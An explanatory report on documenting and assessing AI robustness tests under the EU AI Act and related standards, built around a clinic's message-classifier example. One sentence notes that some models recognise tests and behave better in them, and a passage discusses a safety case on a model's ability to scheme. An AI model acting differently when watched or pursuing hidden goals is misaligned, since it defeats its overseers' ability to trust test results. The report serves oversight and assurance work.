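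The evidence goes into the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents. These points matter most for robustness:

- Point 1: the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones
- Point 2(g): the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and test logs and reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons"
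- Point 3: the system's limitations, its accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data
- Point 4: why the performance metrics suit the system
- Point 6: relevant changes over the system's lifetime

Point 2(g) covers logs and all test reports, not just a summary of the best results. But Annex IV does not explicitly mention the strength of each perturbation, the number of cases, the expected responses or the pass mark. A strict reader could treat these as part of the "testing procedures", while a lenient one might accept a single figure for accuracy on inputs with typos.

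*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, shows how little a lenient reading could require. One yes/no item is whether the provider has completed and recorded reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The clinic could truthfully tick this box even though its classifier missed 16% of urgent messages with typos.

Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and certification bodies must accept. This will save small firms a lot of paperwork, but if the form has no space for test conditions, the records may contain too little detail to be useful.

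Many providers also depend on someone else's model. The amended Act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, with an exception for some free and open-source components. If the clinic builds its classifier on a commercial language model, it should use this agreement to require notice of model updates, since an update can invalidate its test results.

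### When the rules apply and who checks the file

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system, as does the question of who examines the file before launch:

| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from | Who checks conformity |
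|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | December 2, 2027 | The provider may do so if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as CV sorting and credit scoring (Annex III, points 2–8) | December 2, 2027 | The provider |
| Systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | August 2, 2028 | Whoever checks the product under its own law, which may be a notified body or the manufacturer |

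Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the procedure for uses in points 2 to 8 of the Act's list does not involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. So for many of the listed uses, nobody outside the company has to read the robustness tests before launch. National authorities can still ask for the file later, and the provider must keep it for ten years.

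The clinic's classifier might fall into either of the last two rows. The Act's list includes emergency patient triage, and software that guides medical decisions is often a medical device. If a system falls into both rows, the procedure for the product applies.

When a notified body is involved, the European Commission's *Annex VII* allows it to demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can have full access to the test data where relevant, but it can access the trained model only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

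A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning while in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

Systems launched before the relevant date are also exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore launch its classifier in November 2027 and run it for years without an Annex IV file, as long as it made no significant changes to the design.

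### The unfinished standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details that the Act leaves open. These are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one, providers that follow it can presume that they meet the requirements it covers.

The expected standard for robustness was prEN 18229-2, a draft. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from the Spanish supervisor AESIA, describes it as the future foundation for assessing accuracy and robustness. *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a listing from the Serbian standards institute ISS, gives the draft's title as "Accuracy and robustness" and shows that the comment period closed on January 6, 2026, but does not mark the draft as harmonised.

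The series has apparently been reorganised. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency", and the site has a separate entry for prEN 18229-4, "Accuracy". The German institute DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* keeps the old title for the 2026 draft of Part 2 but describes a document about transparency. Part 1 is now called "Logging" and went to public enquiry on May 28, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. These listings don't make clear which part now covers robustness. A developer who follows AESIA's reference may end up with a draft about transparency.

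To try to speed up the work, the European standards bodies agreed in October 2025 that drafts could go straight to publication, without a formal vote, if the public enquiry vote was positive (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025)). One standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, is already out, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

Until harmonised standards or common specifications are available, providers of biometric systems cannot choose to assess themselves, and manufacturers of some regulated products cannot opt out of a third-party check.

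The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is further along but covers only neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview of assessment methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical tests, was a draft for comment in December 2025. Following these documents does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The draft of Part 3 is much more specific than Annex IV about what to record. ISO requires developers to document the intended domain of use and whether each test covers conditions inside or outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. At the start of a project, developers should also describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations. They must then test each perturbation separately and in meaningful combinations where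 possible.

The draft also covers changes that developers could easily overlook. Moving a network to hardware with less precise arithmetic can affect its robustness, so developers should check that it still meets its thresholds. After deployment, they must regularly collect representative data and test the system against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. A clinic that did this would notice if patients began using new dictation software that made different mistakes.

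### The Spanish guide

The December 2025 revision of AESIA's non-binding guide predates the amendment to the Act, which AESIA planned to incorporate later. The guide is still useful because it covers robustness in more practical detail than the Act does.

The guide asks providers to document how they obtained their robustness results, which metrics and thresholds they used, and how to interpret and use the results. It describes several properties they might measure. Stability and sensitivity both describe how far outputs may change when inputs vary within a stated range. An insulin pump's doses, for example, must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Relevance is whether the output depends on the right parts of the input. Reachability, which applies to agents, is whether a series of actions can lead to a goal or to a failure the system should avoid.

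In the example of the false-report classifier, the tester replaces 5% of the words in each report. The record should give the results for true and false reports separately. The guide treats it as especially serious to classify a true report as false, because nobody then deals with it properly. The tester also selects equal numbers of true and false reports, so the overall error rate will not match the rate in use unless the two are equally common there. A reader would also need the word list, the number of altered versions of each report, and the result of a check that the changes did not alter the meaning.

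The guide acknowledges that such tests are local, meaning that their guarantees cover only the tested samples, and recommends making them as extensive as possible. AESIA has a companion guide on what the technical documentation should contain and how long to keep it.

### Two American approaches

The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans covers medical devices whose AI software will change after approval. A manufacturer can describe the planned changes in advance, along with the methods for making and testing them and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. This resembles the AI Act's treatment of planned changes, but the US regulator reviews the test plan before the manufacturer makes the changes.

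The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and applies to any sector. It recommends that developers document their test sets, metrics and testing tools, and how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which they built the system. Documenting generalisation is valuable because the clinic, if it followed the framework, would have to record that it had tested typos but not, say, messages in two languages. Like the AI Act, the framework sets no numerical pass mark.

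### What AI companies publish

Companies that build general-purpose models often publish system cards, which describe a new model and how it was tested. In 2025, the robustness results in the leading laboratories' cards mostly covered attacks, such as prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Results for typos, background noise or irrelevant text were rare.

One exception was *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), in which OpenAI described removing the images from a benchmark of questions about charts. Its earlier o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Buyers need to know about ordinary failures like this. Asadi and colleagues found a far higher rate than GPT-5's in a similar test, but they averaged over several models, so the two results may be compatible. A clinic would need the prompts and settings of both tests to judge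 which was closer to its own use.

Companies seem to be disclosing less in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies out of 100 on how much they revealed about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index had changed some of its criteria and added companies, so the two years' scores are not strictly comparable. It also covers many subjects, such as training data and computing power, so a high score does not mean that a company has published useful robustness tests.

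### The fields of a usable record

A usable test record needs the items in Annex IV and the ISO draft, plus the details that can change how a reader interprets a result. For the clinic's typo test, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version of the classifier, model, prompt and settings; whether the outlier detector was on |
| Operating domain | English messages from the clinic's patients; typos are inside the domain |
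| Inputs | 1,000 real messages, 50 of them urgent; dates, source and any overlap with the training data |
| Perturbation | Types of typo, share of words affected, software version and seed; number of messages actually altered |
| Expected response | The same label as the clean message, unless two nurses judged that the meaning had changed |
| Pass mark | A drop of at most 5 points and at least 95% recall on urgent messages; date of the decision and reasons for it |
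| Procedure | One altered version of each message; number of runs per version |
| Results | 92% clean and 88% with typos, a drop of 4 points (95% interval 2.1 to 5.9); recall on urgent messages down from 96% to 84% |
| Failures | Every wrong label and its direction, including the eight missed urgent messages |
| Logs | All inputs and outputs; for an agent, every tool call and message in order |
| Omissions | Discarded cases, earlier attempts at the test, and untested conditions such as cut-off messages |
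| Decision | Failed on urgent recall; what the clinic changed as a result |
| Sign-off and retesting | Date and names; changes that require a new test, such as a model update |

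## What an assessor can and cannot conclude from the records

Suppose a second clinic is thinking of buying the message classifier, and its assessor receives the first clinic's test file. The file might support any of several claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What the records must contain | What they cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing took place | Dated, signed reports and raw logs | Proof that the developer ran no other tests |
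| This version got this score on these cases | The exact version and settings, and every input, expected response and output | Independent confirmation that the system produced those outputs |
| It will score similarly on new cases of the same kind | How the developer chose the cases, how many are independent, the confidence interval, and what the system trained on | Assurance that future inputs will be of the same kind |
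| It is robust in its operating domain | A list of the conditions in the domain, with results and a pass mark for each | Results for conditions that nobody listed |
| It is safe to use | The harm each failure could do, what staff do with the output, and the fallbacks | A decision about how much harm is acceptable |

An assessor can use statistics to predict from a classifier's score on some messages how well it will do on similar ones. Statistics can't show that the classifier is robust across its whole domain, because the developer's list of conditions may be incomplete, and robustness to typos may not carry over to missing words.

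A system's safety also depends on how it is used, not only on how robust it is. A classifier that misses many urgent messages may be safe if a nurse reads every message within minutes anyway, while a very robust one may be unsafe if nobody is on duty to phone the urgent patients back.

Public records often lack the detail needed to support even a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' reports gave about 17% of these settings on average, and the developers' gave none. Developers may still have the settings on file, so an assessor should ask for them.

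### Whether a score measures robustness

A test can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Its construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presenting these benchmarks offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

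These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers only academic benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, so it can't show whether developers' private tests are better or worse.

Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The clinic's typo test would have the same problem if the software made different kinds of typos from the ones patients make.

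*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Scores from different tests of the same ability should agree, and they should agree less with scores from tests of other abilities. An assessor comparing several classifiers could apply both checks. If two typo tests rank the classifiers in very different orders, at least one test is a poor measure of how well classifiers handle typos. If a typo test ranks them in exactly the same order as a test without typos, it adds little information.

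### Reading a file line by line

Suppose the file describes the operating domain as messages that patients type or dictate, and contains this summary:

- Typos: 1,000 messages, 88% correct
- Billing queries: 300 messages, no failures
- Dictated messages: no entry
- Change log: supplier updated the language model nine days after the last test

If the 1,000 messages with typos are independent, the tested version's accuracy on similar messages was probably between 86% and 90%. But the file doesn't include a score for messages without typos, so the assessor can't tell whether typos caused the errors. It also doesn't break down the 120 errors by urgency. If 50 of the messages were urgent, the classifier could have got all of them wrong or none. The assessor should ask for the score without typos, a description of how the clinic produced the typos, and a table of correct labels against the classifier's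 labels, which alone would show the eight missed emergencies.

The billing result is probably the least useful one in the file to the buyer, although it looks like the best. It supports a failure rate below about 1% on similar queries, provided that the 300 queries aren't variants of a few originals. However, a classifier that sent every message to the billing office would also pass. The assessor should ask how many medical messages were sent to the billing office, and whether any test message combined a billing complaint with a symptom. Oddly, the clinic tested 300 billing queries, where a mistake does little harm, but apparently no messages that break off mid-sentence, perhaps because billing queries were easier to collect.

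The assessor can't tell from the missing dictation entry how the classifier performs, only that the file contains no evidence about a kind of message the clinic itself expects. The file would look the same whether nobody thought of testing dictation or the clinic ran the test, got 79% and left out the result. The assessor should therefore ask whether anyone has run dictated messages through any version of this system, and with what results. A developer can leave out a bad result without lying, but would have to lie to answer "no" to that question. If there are no results, the buyer can ask for a test or send dictated messages straight to reception.

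The model update affects all the other lines. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use, and that developers should retest whatever a change could affect. In its guide, AESIA asks providers to update the robustness documentation, including new results, after each relevant change to the model. The clinic's file contains no results for the system it is now selling.

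The old results are useful as a first guess, since a new version will often behave much like the last one. But it may fail on different messages, which an average score could hide. The assessor should ask the clinic to rerun the whole suite and list every message whose label changed. The clinic already has the messages and the expected responses, so running 1,000 clean messages, 1,000 with typos and 300 billing queries would probably take less than a day.

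### How accurate records can mislead

A developer can give a false impression using only true statements, most simply by running several tests and reporting the best result. Suppose the classifier's true recall on urgent messages with typos is 84%, and the clinic measures it on ten different sets of 50 messages. The best of the ten results will be about 92% on average. If true overall accuracy is 88% and the clinic measures it on ten sets of 1,000 messages, the best result will average only about 89.6%. Selective reporting therefore distorts results from small samples most, and those are often the samples of dangerous cases.

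There is good evidence that selective reporting inflates scores on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people to vote between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, could test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of comparisons with the lower-rated model. Experiments on the real leaderboard showed that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting identical models.

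A developer can also combine scores from different versions of a model. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Each score could be accurate even though no single model achieved all of them. An assessor can guard against this by checking that every result in a file has the same version number.

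A developer may have set the pass mark after seeing the results, so the assessor should look for a record of the decision dated before the test. Such records seem to be rare. Reuel and colleagues collected data on 635 benchmarks, and the field for a link to a plan registered in advance was empty for all of them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests a compromise in which developers publish in advance the kinds of result that would signal a substantial rise in risk, without committing to a rigid threshold.

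Training a system on the same alterations used to test it can make it look more robust than it is. If the clinic used the same typo program for training and testing, the score probably overstates how well the system handles real typos, because training on one kind of noise may not help with a similar kind, as Geirhos and colleagues found with images. The assessor should ask which alterations the training data contained. A clinic that bought its language model from a supplier may not know, so the assessor has good reason to write some new cases.

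Another common gap is between the model tested and the product in use. The clinic may have tested the classifier by feeding it text files, while patients use a web form that cuts messages off after 500 characters. If a patient describes a week of indigestion and then mentions chest pain, the form might remove the mention of chest pain before the message reaches the classifier. In its guide, AESIA asks for identical validation and production environments to avoid failures caused by configuration. The assessor should ask where each test message entered the system and where the clinic recorded the output.

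Averages can hide severe failures. At the clinic, accuracy dropped 4 points while missed emergencies rose fourfold. Averages can also hide what kind of failure occurred, as a single failure rate would have in the fault tests by He and colleagues.

Some models can also recognise a test and behave better in it than they would in ordinary use.

### Safety cases

The records discussed so far are mostly lists of tests. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each piece of evidence linked to the claim it supports. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites ISO/IEC 15026, which requires such an argument to be auditable and to state its assumptions. Doubts that would undermine a claim or its evidence are called defeaters.

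A small part of the clinic's safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The clinic overlooks at most one urgent message with many typos a month |
| Argument | A receptionist checks the non-urgent messages every hour and catches what the classifier missed |
| Evidence | The typo test, and a trial in which nurses plant urgent messages among the others |
| Doubts | Nobody checks at night; the receptionist may grow careless; the supplier may update the model |

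Once the argument is written down, an assessor can work out how good each part has to be. With six urgent, typo-filled messages a day and a 16% miss rate, the classifier misses about 29 a month. To meet the claim, the receptionist must catch all but one of these, or about 97%. By the zero-failure bound, a trial with 100 planted messages would be just large enough to show this, and only if the receptionist found every one. Because the clinic tested only 50 urgent messages, the classifier's true miss rate could be as high as 29%, in which case the receptionist would have to catch 98%. The system's safety now depends mostly on the receptionist, whose performance the typo test didn't measure.

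The assessor's main job is to look for doubts that the developer missed or dismissed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. The company listed several defeaters, or reasons to doubt its argument, but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risks until the developer has dealt with every defeater. They also recommend that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's assessment. This seems wise, because the developer's list could easily steer a reviewer away from a more serious doubt.

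A claim in a safety case is almost never certain, so its author should state how confident they are in it. For example, "at most one missed message a month" is a much weaker claim at 60% confidence than at 95%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for treating this confidence formally in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

The person who writes the case usually wants the system approved, and a long, orderly argument can make weak evidence look stronger. But unlike a set of test reports, the case gives the assessor specific claims to challenge.

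### The limits on proving very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates so low that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate them. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to failure is

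$\mu = \dfrac{10}{-\ln(1 - 10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10} \text{ hours}$

That is more than a million years. Running $n$ copies at once cuts the expected wait for the first failure to $\mu/n$, but with 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years. A reliable estimate would take even longer, because one failure is very little data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours of perfect operation, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

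$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ more hours}) = \dfrac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure needs either to observe a billion failure-free hours or to have strong reasons for confidence before the test starts.

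A good development process is one such reason, but it adds less than developers might hope. Under the same kind of assumption, if a company's method has worked on all of its last eight products, it has a 9/10 chance of working on the ninth. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones. The US National Academies also warn, in a report on dependable software, that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

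The limit is less severe for systems that handle few inputs and can process test inputs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet the flight-software target, while a system with one input a day would need about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted that many real-time systems would meet these conditions, but a message classifier might.

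The clinic's testing is limited by the number of real messages, not by computing time. To show that the classifier misses fewer than one urgent message in 100,000, the clinic would need to test it on about 300,000 urgent messages without a miss. At 15 a day, collecting them would take 55 years. The clinic could generate messages instead, but the result would then depend on how realistic they were and whether their expected responses were right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible for software generally, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the test equipment and the method of judging the answers. They also rejected a single numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

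Frequent updates make the problem worse. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that confidence in the fix comes from running the software for a long time without trouble. If the clinic's supplier updates the model every month, each version handles about 450 urgent messages. Even if a version misses none of them, an assessor can conclude only that its miss rate is probably below about 0.7%. Evidence from earlier versions helps only to the extent that the versions behave alike.

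### What other checks add

An assessor who needs more than documents can rerun the developer's tests, write new ones, or ask for results from ordinary use.

| Check | What it adds | Main costs | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | What the developer tested, on which version, and where the gaps are | A few days of an expert's time | Unreported tests and mistakes in the logs |
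| Rerunning the tests | Confirmation of the scores on the current version | Access to the system, the cases and perhaps private data | Everything the original suite left out |
| The assessor's own hidden cases | Results on cases that the developer could not train on or select | Collecting and labelling cases, keeping them secret and replacing them | Conditions that the assessor did not think of either |
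| Monitoring in use | Real inputs in their real proportions, and changes over time | Continuing work for staff, and harm to users from the first failures | Failures that nobody notices |

Documents are the easiest source to use, and interviews can fill gaps in them with little extra effort. The prototype assurance process in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) includes an interview protocol for each group of people involved with a system. At the clinic, a receptionist might mention that dictated messages often end up in the wrong pile, even though no test report covers them.

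Reruns matter because results from different parties often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sample size, and others may come from different settings. Either way, a buyer who relies on one party's score could easily be misled.

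The developer has to make a rerun possible. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an earlier study of 24 language-model benchmarks found that only four supplied scripts for replicating their results. When the test cases are confidential, the assessor may have to run them on the developer's premises.

Hidden cases provide the best evidence of how the system handles inputs that its developer did not prepare for. The second clinic could take 500 of its own recent messages and have two nurses label each one, which would take about 17 hours of nursing time at a minute per label. This would also test the classifier on the second clinic's patients, who may write differently from the first clinic's. But 500 ordinary messages would include only about 25 urgent ones, so the nurses should add more urgent messages from earlier months. The assessor can report the scores to the developer but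 should not share the messages, because the developer could train on them before the next assessment.

Monitoring is the only one of these checks that can reveal conditions nobody imagined, but a count of failures means little without a count of opportunities to fail. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from driverless-car tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019, which record each time a car left autonomous mode. Zoox had about seven times as many of these events per 1,000 miles as Waymo (0.593 against 0.083), even though it had fewer in total (58 against 224). The reports also miss dangerous driving that did not make the car leave autonomous mode.

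The clinic has the same difficulty with unnoticed failures. An urgent message marked routine may sit unread, and the patient may go to a hospital without complaining. A nurse could check 20 of the roughly 285 messages a day that the classifier marks non-urgent. If the classifier misses one urgent message a day, the nurse will find one about every two weeks. These checks would eventually detect a serious problem, but far too slowly to protect the patients whose messages the classifier misses in the meantime.

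Most buyers can sensibly start by reading the documents to find the gaps, then rerun the existing suite on the current version and put most of the remaining effort into hidden cases aimed at those gaps. Monitoring should then start on the first day of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns leading AI companies, proposes graded levels of assurance for audits. Even a small clinic's assessor could adopt a simple version by stating which of the four checks each conclusion rests on.

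### Whether imperfect records are worthless

A sceptic could argue that such records are worthless because the developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. Careful and careless developers could both submit good results, so the records wouldn't help an assessor tell them apart.

This is a fair objection to favourable summaries, but it overlooks how much an assessor can learn from what is missing. Suppose half of all classifiers handle dictation badly. If developers include a dictation test in 90% of files when the result is good and in 30% when it is bad, the chance that a classifier with no dictation result handles dictation badly is

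$\dfrac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 87.5\%$

How much an assessor can infer from a missing result depends on how common the test is. If developers report it in only 10% of files when the result is good and in 3% when it is bad, then by the same calculation a missing result raises the probability of a bad one only from 50% to 52%. Missing results are therefore most informative when the test is cheap, customary or required. Waymo's July recall form, for example, had no box for test results, so the regulator could infer nothing from their absence. The form did have a box for the cause, and Waymo left it empty, which is more informative because it suggests that the company had not established the cause or preferred not to state it.

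Vague entries are informative for a similar reason. A developer who has measured the effect of typos can write "88%, down from 92%" as easily as "robust to messy text", so one who writes the vague version may have no figures or may prefer not to report them. The assessor can find out by asking for the figures, which a developer who has them should be able to send within a day.

Unfavourable results are usually the most credible part of a file, because the developer had little to gain by including them. When the first clinic records that recall on urgent messages fell to 84%, the assessor learns that the system has a weakness and that the test was hard enough to reveal it. If a file records no failures, the assessor should consider whether the tests were too easy.

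Signed records also let people check a developer's statements later. If the file gives a recall of 84% and monitoring finds 60%, the buyer has grounds to demand an explanation or a refund. Without the file, the developer could deny having promised better performance.

Assessors can make the records much less useful by penalising recorded failures. If the second clinic rejects every classifier whose file contains a failed test, developers will soon stop recording failures. The clinic would do better to ask what the developer changed after each failure, and to count a failed test followed by a fix and a full rerun in the developer's favour.
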